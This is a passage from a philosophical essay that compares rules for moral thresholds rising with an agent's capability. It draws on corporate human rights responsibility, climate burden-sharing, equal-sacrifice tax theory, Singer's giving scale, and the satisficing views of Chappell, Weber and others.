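The legal scholar Stepan Wood (2012) defends a narrower form of the idea in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*. He defines leverage as the ability to influence the actions of others through one's relationships with them. Leverage creates a responsibility only if the company has a morally significant connection to the victim or the violator. Human rights must also be under substantial threat, and the company must be able to make things better without more than a modest sacrifice. The responsibility comes in degrees, and it includes doing good as well as avoiding harm.

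Wood's conditions answer Ruggie's first objection well. They exclude companies without a significant connection and companies that would have to sacrifice a lot, so they do not imply that whoever can help must help. They answer the complaint about vagueness less well, because "modest", "substantial" and "morally significant" all require judgment, and a company's lawyers will judge differently from its critics.

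The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, largely followed Ruggie. They ask companies to avoid causing or contributing to abuses through their own activities. They also ask companies to try to prevent or reduce abuses that their business relationships link directly to their operations, products or services, even if the companies did not contribute to them. Once such a link exists, a company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it should look for ways to gain it or consider ending the relationship.

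A clothing company whose supplier locks workers inside the factory therefore has a responsibility under both approaches. The approaches can differ over a mining company whose partner, the national government, is persecuting a minority in a distant province. The mine has nothing to do with the persecution, so the Principles do not require the company to act. Wood's first condition requires only a significant connection to the violator, and a business partnership might well qualify. If a private warning would place little burden on the company and be likely to help, the company has a responsibility to speak under Wood's argument.

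The Principles apply to companies of every size, but the means a company should use depend on its size and circumstances. Greater capability therefore affects how much a company must do about an abuse it is linked to, but does not by itself make the company responsible for other abuses. Ruggie's argument against going further is strongest as a case for clear rules that thousands of companies could follow. It is weaker as an account of what a company morally owes, since almost nobody thinks a passer-by needs a prior connection to a drowning child to have a duty to help.

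### Capacity in climate policy

Governments negotiating over climate change have to divide a burden between strong and weak agents. *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities* notes that international climate agreements have never listed the criteria for a fair division. But negotiators refer to countries' responsibility for the problem, their stage of development, and their financial, technological and institutional capacity to act.

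The Greenhouse Development Rights framework, backed by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Christian Aid and the Stockholm Environment Institute, turns some of these criteria into a formula. Earlier agreements sorted countries into lists with different kinds of commitment. *Greenhouse Development Rights* (2009) instead places developed and developing countries on a single scale, using an index that combines each country's responsibility for emissions with its capacity.

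The framework counts only income above a "development threshold" as capacity. Its 2008 edition set the threshold at $7,500 per person per year, adjusted for price differences. People below that level are still escaping poverty, so their income does not add to what their country owes.

Two imaginary countries each have ten people and a total income of $100,000. In the first, everyone earns $10,000, which is $2,500 above the $7,500 threshold, so the country's capacity is $25,000. In the second, nine people earn $5,000 and one earns $55,000. Only the rich person earns more than the threshold, so the country's capacity is $47,500, nearly twice that of the first country despite the same average income. A poor country with a wealthy minority therefore has to pay something, while a country where everyone earned $5,000 would have no capacity.

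The index also gives weight to emissions, which partly answers Miller's objection that a pure capacity principle ignores who caused the problem. He still rejects the framework because he thinks such proposals pursue a wider egalitarian agenda "under the guise of a mechanism for tackling global warming". He also thinks countries that feel they have earned their wealth will not see why they should pay more because they are economically successful. He would exempt countries where poverty is endemic and ask the rest to bear equal costs per person.

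Miller's objection about how some agents became able has some force between two countries that started with the same advantages, but less where people were simply born into a rich country. He himself argues that people who claim the benefits of their nation's economic development should also accept responsibility for the harm it did to outsiders, though he doubts that emissions before the mid-1980s did enough harm on their own to create a large debt.

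Miller and the framework also mean different things by capacity. The framework measures how much a country can afford to pay, while Miller considers how much it would cost the country to cut its emissions. A rich country that already runs on hydroelectric power could afford to pay a great deal, but further cuts there would be expensive. A poorer country that burns coal in old power stations might be able to cut emissions cheaply but have little money to spare. If the rich country pays for new power stations in the poorer one, the cuts are made where they cost least, and the country better able to afford them pays.

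## By what rule could a threshold rise with capability?

The Greenhouse Development Rights framework uses a formula to convert a country's capacity into a share of the costs. A threshold that rises with an agent's capability also needs a formula. Slote suggested that "enough" might depend on the best results the agent can attain, but many formulas fit that suggestion, and they set very different thresholds.

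A fractional rule could set the threshold T at half of the best attainable outcome M, a fixed-gap rule at M minus 20 people, and a square-root rule at twice the square root of M. The constants one half, 20 and 2 are arbitrary. The table shows how many people each agent must save in a year, how long that takes, and the required share.

| Rule | Agent A (M = 10) | Agent B (M = 100) | Agent C (M = 10,000) |
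|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional: T = M/2 | 5 people, 1,000 hours, 50% | 50 people, 1,000 hours, 50% | 5,000 people, 1,000 hours, 50% |
| Fixed gap: T = M − 20 | 0 people, 0 hours, 0% | 80 people, 1,600 hours, 80% | 9,980 people, 1,996 hours, 99.8% |
| Square root: T = 2√M | 6.3 people, 1,265 hours, 63% | 20 people, 400 hours, 20% | 200 people, 40 hours, 2% |

Under the fractional rule, every agent owes the same proportion of what it could do. Because each agent works at a constant rate and has 2,000 hours, each also owes the same number of hours.

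The fixed-gap rule lets every agent leave the same amount of good undone, here 20 people unsaved. Saving that many would take A 4,000 hours, so A may take the whole year off, while B may take off 400 hours and C only four. This is a kind of equality for the people in danger, since no agent's free time leaves more than 20 of them unsaved, but it is very unequal for the agents, because C has to come close to maximizing.

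It is harder to say what the square-root rule treats as equal. Multiplying an agent's capability by 100 always raises its threshold tenfold. The number of people each agent must save, multiplied by its required share, is also always four, but it is hard to see why that product should matter morally. The rule is best understood as a compromise between a fixed threshold and the fractional rule, which would raise the threshold a hundredfold for the same increase in capability.

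The square-root rule requires C to save ten times as many people as B, but in a tenth of the time. Whenever T rises with M but by a smaller proportion, the required amount of good rises while the required share falls. So someone can hold C to a higher standard than B and still leave C with much more free time. A fixed threshold of 20 people allowed C to stop after four hours, and anyone who thought that was wrong may not be much happier with 40 hours, which is one working week. A still has to work more than 30 times as long as C.

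The square-root rule also goes wrong for very weak agents. An agent who could save only one person would have to save two. Since "ought" implies "can", we have to add that T never exceeds M, so anyone who can save four people or fewer must save everyone they can.

### When even the best outcome is bad

The figures so far count people saved, so M is never negative. But many consequentialists assign a value to the whole outcome, and sometimes every available outcome is bad. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger, each death counts as −1, and Agent B can save 100 of them. B's best attainable outcome is −900. A threshold of half that is −450, which B could reach only by saving 550 people, so nothing B can do is good enough. Dividing by a half instead of multiplying would set the threshold at −1,800, which B could meet by saving no one, or even by saving no one and killing 800 other people.

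Bradley's comparative formula, quoted in Rogers (2010), *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, avoids both results by using a fixed gap. An act is right if and only if its utility plus some positive number n is at least as great as the utility of the best alternative. If n is 20, B must bring about an outcome of −920 or better, which means saving at least 80 people, as in the table. The formula works for both good and bad outcomes because the distance between two outcomes does not depend on where we put zero.

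A defender of the fractional rule can instead adopt Hurka's wording, which requires a comparative satisficer to make a reasonable percentage of the largest possible improvement. B can improve the outcome from −1,000 to −900, and half of that improvement is 50 people. But this brings back the problem Jamieson and Elliot had with contributions, because we have to choose the situation from which to measure the improvement.

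### Equal sacrifice and the theory of taxation

None of these formulas includes what the agent gives up. Under the fractional rule, Mulgan's Achilles may type half the number on the screen and leave everyone else in poverty, even though a larger number would require no sacrifice from him. Hurka's objection about relieving only part of someone's pain applies here too.

We could avoid this by basing the threshold on sacrifice, meaning lost welfare rather than effort. Economists have studied this kind of sacrifice for more than a century to work out how to share taxes so that everyone sacrifices equally. Their results also apply to charity, where a donor with more income can do more good, and the required share is the proportion of income the donor must give.

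*Progressive Taxation and the Equal Sacrifice Principle* (Young 1986) credits the formal approach to A. J. Cohen Stuart, who published it in 1889. Cohen Stuart saw that "equal sacrifice" could mean that everyone loses the same amount of welfare or that everyone loses the same percentage of it. If an extra dollar matters less to people who have more, the rich must pay more than the poor on either reading, but not necessarily a higher percentage of their income.

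Suppose welfare is the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Someone with income y who gives away d has y − d left. If everyone must lose the same amount of welfare, c, then:

ln(y) − ln(y − d) = c

The left side equals ln(y / (y − d)), so the ratio of income before giving to income after giving must be the same for everyone. The proportion given, d/y, is then also the same and equals 1 − e^(−c). If c is about 0.105, everyone gives 10%. As *Pledge schedules under equal sacrifice of utility* points out, a pledge to give a fixed percentage takes an equal amount of welfare from each donor if welfare is logarithmic in income. The fractional rule does the same for A, B and C if an hour of work is equally hard for all of them.

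Now suppose that money loses its value faster, so that welfare is −1/y. Under the logarithm, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone with ten times the income, while here it is worth only a hundredth as much. Equal sacrifice now means:

1/(y − d) − 1/y = c

Solving for the proportion of income given yields d/y = cy/(1 + cy), which rises with income. If we choose c so that a person earning $60,000 gives 1%, one earning $300,000 gives 4.8% and one earning $3 million gives 33.6%.

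If the value of an extra dollar falls with income more slowly than a logarithmic welfare function implies, equal sacrifice requires a smaller share of income from richer people. For example, if welfare is the square root of income, small gifts that reduce everyone's welfare equally grow roughly with the square root of income. A square-root rule for donors would therefore equalize sacrifice if a dollar were worth about a third as much to someone ten times richer.

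### How quickly does money lose its value?

The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly an extra dollar comes to matter less as income rises. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, 2 for −1/y and one half for the square root. Most of the estimates collected in *Pledge schedules under equal sacrifice of utility* lie between 1 and 2, with happiness surveys giving about 1.26. If these estimates are right, the square-root rule would have rich donors give far too little. But the post warns that many estimates measure people's attitudes to risk, or to spending now rather than later, which may not match how much a dollar matters to people with different incomes.

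Young found that an elasticity of about 1.65 to 1.75 fits the American and West German income taxes of the time, if those taxes reflected what each society saw as equal sacrifice. Because the estimate assumes equal sacrifice, it can't show that the taxes were fair. More generally, Young later proved that almost any sensible tax schedule takes equal welfare from everyone under some utility function. The equal sacrifice rule therefore gives us a schedule only if we have independent evidence of how people's welfare depends on money.

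This is a problem for *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving* (2023), which criticizes a proposal by the philosophers William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord that most people in the richer half of affluent countries should give at least 10% of their income. The article compares a school secretary in New York, who takes home $40,000 a year, with a surgeon who takes home $300,000. After giving 10%, the secretary would struggle to pay for rent and childcare, while the surgeon would hardly notice, so the article calls the flat rate unfair. But it also cites evidence that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. On that evidence, giving 10% would reduce both people's welfare by the same amount.

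The complaint makes more sense if we count only the income people have left after paying for necessities. If necessities cost each of them $30,000, the secretary has $10,000 to spare and the surgeon $270,000. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of this spare income. Equal sacrifice then means giving an equal proportion of it, which is a larger proportion of take-home pay for the surgeon. At 10% of spare income, the secretary would give $1,000, or 2.5% of take-home pay, and the surgeon $27,000, or 9%.

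On Cohen Stuart's other reading, everyone loses the same percentage of their welfare, but if welfare is logarithmic, the amount a household has to give depends on the unit of currency. *Pledge schedules under equal sacrifice of utility* takes an American household with an income of $83,780 and sets the percentage of welfare so that the household gives 10% of its income. At that same percentage, it has to give 13.77% if its income is written in cents and 17.83% if it is written in Indonesian rupiah. A percentage of welfare only makes sense if we know where zero welfare is, and changing the unit moves zero. The remedy is to pick a base income at which nobody has to give anything and to measure other incomes as multiples of it. The rule then depends heavily on that base, much as the fractional rule depended on where we started measuring improvements.

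### Leveling incomes from the top

If welfare is logarithmic in income, a person earning $60,000 who gives $600 loses as much welfare as a person earning $3 million who gives $30,000. Kwa, in *A sliding scale for donation percentage*, thinks people should obviously give up more welfare when others gain more from each unit they give up. That seems right, and it is a reason to require the rich to sacrifice more welfare, not just more money.

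A principle of equal marginal sacrifice is the most extreme version of this idea. It requires that the last dollar each person gives reduce their welfare by the same amount. If money affects everyone's welfare in the same way and each extra dollar adds less than the one before, this is possible only if all givers have the same income left. So the richest person gives alone until their remaining income equals the next richest person's, and then those two give together.

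To raise $1 million from three people earning $60,000, $300,000 and $3 million, we would take all of it from the richest. To raise $2.8 million, we would take $2.75 million from the richest and $50,000 from the next, leaving both with $250,000. The person earning $60,000 would pay nothing until the other two had come down to $60,000. The economist Murray Rothbard's *Power and Market* describes the same pattern, with a government that needs $20,000 and takes it all from Jones, who is richer than Smith.

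Rothbard objects that people value money differently, and that Jones may be so outraged by the procedure that he sacrifices much more than Smith. The first point is fair. But if outrage counted, people could reduce what they owed by resenting it. That is as hard to accept as letting callousness reduce a person's obligations.

Equal marginal sacrifice also keeps the total sacrifice as small as possible. The economist Richard Musgrave, quoted in *Musgrave's few words on Pigou, Bentham, and Rawls*, traced the principle to the utilitarian aim of maximizing welfare, and noted that this left open why anyone should accept it as fair. Satisficers have reason to be wary of a principle with that origin, since they don't require anyone to maximize. Among the three agents, the last rescue would have to reduce each agent's welfare by the same amount. Because a rescue takes A 200 hours and C 12 minutes,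 C would have to be close to exhaustion before A had to start. Kwa also mentions the practical problem that people who had to give away everything above a certain income would have no selfish reason to earn more.

### Singer's giving scale

In *The Life You Can Save* (2022), Singer recommends a schedule of giving for Americans with pre-tax incomes above $40,000. Like income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the income within its range. People give 1% of their income up to $81,000, then 5% up to $140,000, 10% up to $320,000, 15% up to $480,000, 20% up to $2 million, 25% up to $11 million, a third up to $53 million, and half of anything above that.

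Someone earning $60,000 gives $600. Someone earning $300,000 gives $810 on the first $81,000, $2,950 on the next $59,000 and $16,000 on the remaining $160,000, which comes to $19,760, or 6.6%. Someone earning $3 million gives $349,760 on the first $2 million and $250,000 on the rest, a total of $599,760, or 20%.

The next table compares Singer's scale with equal sacrifice at several elasticities, in each case with a person earning $60,000 giving $600. The last row is Kwa's schedule, which takes the same percentage of logarithmic welfare from everyone, measured from a base income of about $39,000. Kwa set it by choosing, somewhat arbitrarily, that people earning $75,000 should give 10% and people earning $10 million should give 60%. Some figures are rounded.

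| Schedule | Income of $60,000 | Income of $300,000 | Income of $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice, elasticity 0.5 | $600 (1%) | $1,340 (0.4%) | $4,250 (0.1%) |
| Equal sacrifice, elasticity 1 | $600 (1%) | $3,000 (1%) | $30,000 (1%) |
| Equal sacrifice, elasticity 1.26 | $600 (1%) | $4,500 (1.5%) | $82,000 (2.7%) |
| Equal sacrifice, elasticity 2 | $600 (1%) | $14,400 (4.8%) | $1,007,000 (33.6%) |
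| Singer's scale | $600 (1%) | $19,760 (6.6%) | $599,760 (20%) |
| Kwa's schedule | $4,000 (6.6%) | $85,000 (28%) | $1,535,000 (51%) |

At the elasticity that happiness surveys suggest, Singer's scale rises much faster than equal sacrifice would require. If welfare is logarithmic in income, a person earning $3 million gives up about 22 times as much welfare under the scale as a person earning $60,000. A defender of the scale therefore has to explain why the rich should sacrifice more welfare than others. One possible explanation is Kwa's point about how much good their sacrifice does.

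Singer's explanation is that nobody on the scale would suffer significant hardship, and he doubts that the rich would be noticeably less happy. The Life You Can Save, the organization named after the book, similarly describes the recommended amounts in *Take the Pledge* as having a barely noticeable effect on donors' standard of living. This reasoning limits everyone's burden without requiring equal burdens. The very rich may stay within that limit even if they give an enormous percentage. Singer notes that if Warren Buffett gave away 99% of his $84 billion, he would still have $840 million.

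At the other end, The Life You Can Save's calculator suggests that Americans earning less than $40,000 give whatever they can afford without undue hardship, rather than a set amount. The post *The Life You Can Save suggests people earning 40 to 80 k$/year* questions the 1% rate just above that level and argues that the best recommendation is the one that would bring donations closest to their ideal level. Actual giving does not follow the scale. In a survey from 2000 that Singer cites, Americans earning under $20,000 gave 4.6% of their income, a higher percentage than any other group earning up to $300,000.

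Singer admits that the scale falls far short of what his argument about preventing harm requires. Most people could give more without sacrificing anything nearly as important as the lives they would save. He thinks the public moral code should be the one with the best consequences, and a code that demanded nearly everything would discourage people from giving at all. He would base public praise and blame on the easier standard, but he holds that individuals deciding what to do themselves cannot use human nature as an excuse.

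Chappell and Weber also define the threshold by blame, but their test is whether blame is fitting, while Singer's is whether it is useful. If a new advertising campaign made people willing to give twice as much, Singer would have a reason to raise his scale, even though nobody's income or sacrifice had changed. The scale shows that a rising threshold can be simple enough to use, but it is weak evidence about where the moral threshold lies, because Singer chose the rates partly for their effect on donors.

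### What has to be measured?

Singer's scale bases what people owe on their annual income, which *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving* considers a poor measure of what they can afford. Someone with $100 billion in houses and a bank account that pays no interest would have no income and so owe nothing. The article proposes counting wealth too, and letting people with few savings keep more of their income in case they fall ill or lose their job.

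Money that someone already has is part of their current capability, but it is less clear whether to count abilities they could acquire. Suppose a 500-hour course would let Agent A work as fast as B. A could then save 75 people in the rest of the year, instead of the ten it could save without training. If M covers the whole year, the fractional rule requires A to save 37 or 38 people, which it can only do by taking the course. If M covers only the coming week, the course saves no one in that time and A's threshold stays very low. So we cannot decide whether potential capability counts without also choosing a period.

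The period a formula covers affects the hours owed even when an agent's abilities do not change. The next table shows the total hours owed in a year when each formula is applied once to the whole year and when it is applied separately to each of 250 eight-hour days.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional, by the year or by the day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixed gap, by the year | 0 | 1,600 | 1,996 |
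| Fixed gap, by the day | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Square root, by the year | 1,265 | 400 | 40 |
| Square root, by the day | 2,000 | 2,000 | 632 |

Applied daily, the fixed-gap rule requires nothing of B, who cannot save 20 people in a day. The square-root rule takes up all of B's time, because it requires everything of an agent who can save four people or fewer, and B saves less than one even on the best day. We could adjust the 20 and the 2 to suit a shorter period, but we would still have to say which period was the right one. Only the fractional rule avoids this question, which is a real advantage, but it does so only if the agents work at a constant rate.

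Singer's scale has the same problem. A novelist who earns $3 million in one year and nothing in the next nine would give $599,760. An accountant who earns $300,000 in each of the ten years has the same total income but would give $197,600 in all. Averaging the novelist's income over the decade would be fairer. A longer period also allows for donors who could do more good by investing their money and giving it away later, which *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving* accepts as a possible reason to wait. However, these donors may never give the money away.

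We also have to decide whose estimate of capability counts. Suppose C can save five people an hour but thinks it can save only one, and so puts its M at 2,000 instead of 10,000. By its own estimate, C must save 1,000 people instead of 5,000 under the fractional rule, and 1,980 instead of 9,980 under the fixed-gap rule. Under the square-root rule it must save 89 instead of 200, so the same mistake lowers the requirement by less.

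The best standard is the estimate a careful agent in C's position would make. Relying on C's own estimate would reward wishful thinking, while holding C to the facts would condemn it for failing to use a speed it had no way of knowing about. This standard fits our treatment of the novice playing Karpov, where we counted only results that an agent can reach through choices it is in a position to identify.

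Estimates of sacrifice need a similar standard. *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving* borrows an example from Christian Barry and Holly Lawford-Smith, in which a miser is distraught at giving away a little money, while a doctor treats poor patients in hard conditions and feels no loss because she is living her dream. Judged by their feelings, the miser sacrificed more. Barry and Lawford-Smith would instead ask how people should reasonably be affected, based partly on what most people find hard. But that standard should not assume that giving away 10% feels the same as earning 10% less. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, the article notes, so donors may miss money they once had more than others miss money they never earned.

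## When does a rising threshold become a demand to do the most good possible?

A threshold below M leaves agents some room to do less than their best. Under several rules that room shrinks as agents become more capable, until the most capable must do everything they can, or very nearly everything. The fixed-gap rule, which lets every agent leave the same amount of good undone, is the simplest example. If the gap is g, the threshold is M − g, and dividing by M gives the required share:

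T/M = 1 − g/M

As M grows, g/M approaches zero and the share approaches 100%. With a gap of 20 people, the share was 99.8% for Agent C. An agent who saves 500 people an hour could save a million in a year. With the same gap, its share is 99.998%, and it may rest for only 2.4 minutes of that year. Under a fixed threshold of 20 people, it could stop after working for 2.4 minutes. A satisficer who replaces the fixed threshold with a fixed gap therefore goes from requiring almost nothing of very capable agents to requiring almost everything they can do.

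A gap that grows more slowly than M has the same effect, but more gradually. Suppose the gap is twice the square root of M. Agent C may then leave 200 people unsaved and rest for 40 hours, while the agent who saves 500 people an hour may rest for only four. The required share still rises, from 98% to 99.8%. It stays constant only if the gap grows in proportion to M, which turns the gap rule into the fractional rule. If an agent could always save one more person than any number it chose, there is no best outcome, so M does not exist and neither fractional nor gap rules give an answer.

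However, a share close to 100% is not always a heavy burden. If only 1,000 people are in danger, C's M falls to 1,000 and the rule requires C to save 980 of them, which takes 196 hours. The fixed gap takes up nearly all of C's time only when more people are in danger than C can save.

### A limit on effort

Chappell's willpower satisficing limits the effort required of an agent instead of the good the agent may leave undone. It sets a ceiling, X, on the willpower an agent must use. An act is permissible if and only if no alternative would do more good while taking no more willpower than X, or than the act itself if the act takes more than X. So agents who choose to use more than X must not waste the extra effort.

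If an hour of work takes the same effort from every agent, a ceiling of 200 hours requires 10% of M from each, which is one person for A, ten for B and a thousand for C. Greater speed therefore raises the threshold but not its share of M.

Greater stamina does bring it closer. The twin of Agent B described earlier finds the work half as hard and so owes 400 hours. The next table adds twins who find the work even easier. All of them save people at B's rate and have an M of 100.

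| Effort per hour, compared with B | Hours owed | People saved | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 200 | 10 | 10% |
| Half | 400 | 20 | 20% |
| A fifth | 1,000 | 50 | 50% |
| A tenth | 2,000 | 100 | 100% |

An agent must do the most good possible whenever that takes no more effort than the ceiling allows. This can happen because the agent hardly tires or because there is little left to do. If 600 people are in danger, C must save them all, because it can do so in 120 hours without exceeding the ceiling.

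Because Chappell's ceiling depends on how much an agent already cares about others, it can also fall. In one example, a selfish person becomes more caring and then needs only a quarter as much willpower to treat people decently, so the ceiling falls to a quarter of its earlier level. This gives some relief to agents who find helping easy because they are kind, but presumably not to those who find it easy because they have unusual stamina, since stamina is not a form of concern. Chappell accepts that even the kindest agents must do the most good possible if doing so takes them no effort.

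A case about a man called Adam shows how demanding this can be. Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions, and he must choose between saving five strangers and saving his best friend. He could choose the strangers without inner struggle, but he knows that he would then grieve for the rest of his life once the pill wore off. Chappell is inclined to say that Adam has to save the five if that is really the best act. If lost welfare counts as a burden, Adam's burden is enormous, and Chappell concedes that a measure combining effort and welfare could excuse him. The choice of measure matters a great deal for capable agents, because an agent with extraordinary willpower would always be in Adam's position, able to give up almost anything without a struggle, however much it lost.

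The ceiling also protects rest better than it protects hobbies. Suppose C plans to spend 200 hours saving people and 300 training for a marathon, and the training takes as much willpower as the rescues. C could save 1,500 more people with the same 500 hours of effort, so the plan is wrong, although C could permissibly spend the 300 hours resting. Chappell regards this as the most serious objection to the view. He replies that never directing any effort toward one's own projects would be very hard to sustain over a lifetime, even if giving up one marathon may look easy. This reply is convincing as applied to most people. Chappell accepts that agents who would find it just as easy to direct every effort toward moral goals ought to do so.

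### Is it wrong to do less than the best when the best costs nothing?

Slote thought that a lesser good could be enough even when the agent would lose nothing by doing more. His dead warrior, for example, could just as easily have asked the gods for more. In another of his cases, a poor family's car breaks down outside a resort hotel, and the manager lets them stay for free. She gives them the first empty cabin on her list that is large enough and in good repair, without checking for a better one. Slote thought this was benevolent enough.

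Most readers will agree about the manager, but reading the whole list would take her some time. If she already knew that two cabins were empty and had both keys in her hand, it would be harder to justify giving the family the worse one.

Chappell thinks only sparing the agent an unacceptable burden can justify a worse outcome, so if the best act involves no burden, the agent must do it. Bradley's agent, who interferes to prevent good, seems to do something worse than a manager who fails to offer the better cabin. But the difference between interfering and failing to offer should not matter in itself to a consequentialist, and neither agent has anything to gain.

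Turri's *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* retells a case, devised by Mulgan, in which allowing the second best has terrible consequences. A trolley carrying ten people is rolling toward a cliff. Mary can stop it with a heavy sandbag and save all ten, or slow it with a light one, in which case two will die. She can also shoot a bystander named Bob, whose body will stop the trolley. None of these options requires any sacrifice from her. If an outcome with two deaths is good enough, an outcome with one death must be too, so a satisficer who lets Mary throw the light sandbag also has to let her shoot Bob.

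Turri answers that the light sandbag is not good enough, because an outcome can be good enough only if it is at least as good as the best one the agent could have achieved without sacrificing anything of appreciable personal importance. This condition also requires Mulgan's Achilles to type the full number of poor people into his keypad. Turri sees no interesting sense in which requiring a better outcome is too demanding when the agent gives up nothing for it. The condition is less helpful when the better outcome requires a sacrifice. If throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyze Mary, the condition no longer rules out the light one, and Turri is not sure that she would have to throw the heavy one.

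A duty to take the best option that requires no sacrifice can still seem absurd when very little is at stake. *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* points out that Chappell's view implies that a person at a vending machine does wrong by knowingly choosing lemonade if cola would make them happier at the same price. The philosopher J. O. Urmson called such implications preposterous. Hurka's view that there is no moral demand to make a contented person happier explains why. But that view doesn't cover the people C could save, who have far more at stake. If C could save them without giving anything up, a demand to save as many as possible would be hard to reject.

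### Just above the effort ceiling

C's rescues do take effort, and a limit on effort leads to strange results once an agent goes slightly beyond it. The philosopher Joe Horton imagines a collapsing building about to crush two children. Someone could save one child or both, but either way the building would crush the rescuer's arms. The sacrifice is so great that the person is allowed to do nothing. But anyone who decides to make it should save both children. Chappell's formula gives the same result, because saving the second child takes no further effort.

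In Slater's variation, the second child has a cold that the rescuer would catch, so saving both children is very slightly harder than saving one. Chappell's formula permits the rescuer to save only one. In a similar case from Weber, a rescuer has to lose a leg to stop a runaway trolley. He can then push a heavy man off a nearby bridge or hobble a little farther and push a sandbag. The formula permits him to kill the man to avoid a few more moments of pain.

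To avoid such results, Chappell suggests that the ceiling should vary with context, so that nobody may do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Very capable agents are in this situation all the time. Suppose A and C have both worked 210 hours, ten more than the ceiling. With another 12 minutes of work, A would save a thousandth of a life on average, while C would save a whole life.

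Slater considers a revised rule under which agents who exceed the ceiling must choose the best option that takes roughly the same effort. If they have to look for a better option only once, the result depends on where "roughly the same" ends. Suppose £50 saves one child and £100 saves two, but £100 feels like much more to a donor than any sum from £50 to £99. The donor must then give £99 instead of £50, but the rule lets the extra £49 go on toys for the first child, even though one more pound would save a second.

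If agents have to reconsider how much to do after each increase, C must add 12 minutes, then another 12, and so on until it has worked all 2,000 hours. But C would have done nothing wrong by stopping at 200 hours. Slater calls a closely related proposal the worst of both worlds, because it is lenient toward people who do the minimum and harsh toward those who try to do more.

The ceiling causes a different problem for agents who have not yet reached it. Weber describes someone who receives an extra bouquet of flowers because of a billing error. They could take it to an elderly neighbor, who would enjoy it a little, but the weather is bad and they are comfortable in their chair. The walk takes far less effort than any plausible ceiling, so Chappell's formula makes it a duty. Weber replies that staying at home is much too trivial to deserve moral blame, and that most of us regard such small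 favors as going beyond duty.

This matters most for an agent who can meet serious needs quickly. If C took 120 hours to save all 600 people in danger, C would still be 80 hours below the ceiling and might have to spend those hours on something as minor as delivering flowers.

### Weighing the extra good against the extra burden

Weber concludes that a rule should limit neither the good nor the burden on its own, but should compare them. For an act b and a more burdensome act a with a better outcome, the burden-utility ratio is:

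(goodness of a − goodness of b) / (burden of a − burden of b)

An act is permissible if no alternative with a better outcome is equally or less burdensome, and no better but more burdensome alternative does enough additional good to justify the extra burden. The flowers are not a duty because the neighbor's pleasure is too small to justify the trouble. The man with the sandbag must hobble to the farther bridge because a few moments of pain would save a life.

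Weber does not say how high the ratio has to be. Suppose that 0.1 people saved per hour is enough. If C works 2,000 hours instead of none, it saves 10,000 more people, or five per hour. If it works 2,000 hours instead of 1,999, it saves five more people in one more hour, which is the same ratio. It is therefore wrong for C to work less than the full year. The ratio is always 0.05 for B and 0.005 for A, so neither has to work at all.

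The required share jumps from 0% to 100% between B and C. A different ratio only changes where the jump occurs. At 0.01 people per hour, B would also owe all 2,000 hours, and at ten per hour even C would owe nothing. As long as every hour is equally productive and equally burdensome, no ratio requires an agent to work for only part of the year. Weber is not troubled by the mere fact that small differences can decide whether an act is permissible, since that is also true of maximizing. But here a small difference in speed could decide whether an agent owes nothing or a year of full-time work.

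The rule has the same structure as the agent-centered prerogative that Samuel Scheffler proposed in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). The prerogative allows people to give their own interests a fixed multiple of the weight they give other people's. They may choose a worse outcome unless it is worse by more than that multiple of the sacrifice they would avoid. Suppose an hour's work reduces an agent's welfare by one ten-thousandth as much as death reduces a victim's. If the agent may give its own losses a thousand times as much weight as the victim's, it has to help once it can save more than 0.1 people per hour. So C would have to work all year even with that weighting.

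Scheffler defends the structure on the grounds that an agent's own point of view has independent moral importance, so the burdens have to be losses of welfare. Weber defends it without that assumption, and so can also measure burdens in effort.

If we measure effort, though, the ratio of extra good to extra effort depends on the agent's psychology. Slater imagines a rescuer who must lose her legs to reach either a sandbag or a gun, and who hates the bystander Bob so much that turning toward the sandbag would take far more willpower. The extra good of sparing Bob may then be too small for the extra effort, and the rule lets her shoot him. Slater considers counting the effort a typical agent would need instead. That protects Bob, but it gives up the reason for measuring effort, which was that demands fall on an actual agent's will. It would also mean that a tireless agent owed no more than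 an easily tired one, so Mulgan's fit doctor, Speedy, could rest while patients were waiting.

### Fifty euros at a time

Weber supposes that each €50 someone donates saves one life, so €1,000 saves 20 people and €1,050 saves 21. Because this ratio is constant, if the first €50 is worth giving to save a life, so is the €50 that raises the total from €1,000 to €1,050. It seems that the donor has to keep giving until there is nothing left.

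Weber adapted this series from Ulla Wessels's chapter in *Supererogation* (2015), edited by Cowley. Wessels discusses people who already do more than duty requires. In the most extreme version, someone who plans to give €10,000 could save about 100 more people with each additional €50. Giving exactly €10,000 seems wrong when another €50 would do so much more good. The same is true at €10,050, at €10,100, and so on up to €50,000 or beyond, so a donor who only wanted to be generous ends up with a duty to live in hardship.

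Wessels proposes a "bulk discount" for people who have already done a lot or are badly off. For example, someone giving €10,000 might have to add €50, while someone giving €11,000 would have to add only €25. Weber shows that the ratio rule could include such a discount by applying an exponential function to the burdens, so that each extra unit counts for more when the agent is already heavily burdened.

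However, Weber thinks the ratio can stay the same, because the burden itself increases. Giving €50 reduces someone's welfare more if they have already given away most of their money than if they have given nothing. Willpower may run out in a similar way. If the twenty-first hour of strenuous work is harder than the first, it already does less good per unit of effort, without any discount. If it is no harder, Weber sees no reason to treat it differently, since it does just as much good.

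Some people will reject that last step. In Jamieson and Elliot's example, a volunteer builds houses six nights a week. The volunteer may find a seventh night no harder than the first, but most of us would still think it permissible to spend that night watching television, apparently because of the work already done. Wessels's discount can explain this judgment, but a constant ratio applied to each night's effort cannot.

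For our agents, Weber's reply and Wessels's discount can have the same effect. Suppose the first hour of work counts as one unit of burden and the weight of an hour doubles every 200 hours worked, either because the work gets harder or because the rule includes a discount. The required ratio is still 0.1 people saved per unit of burden.

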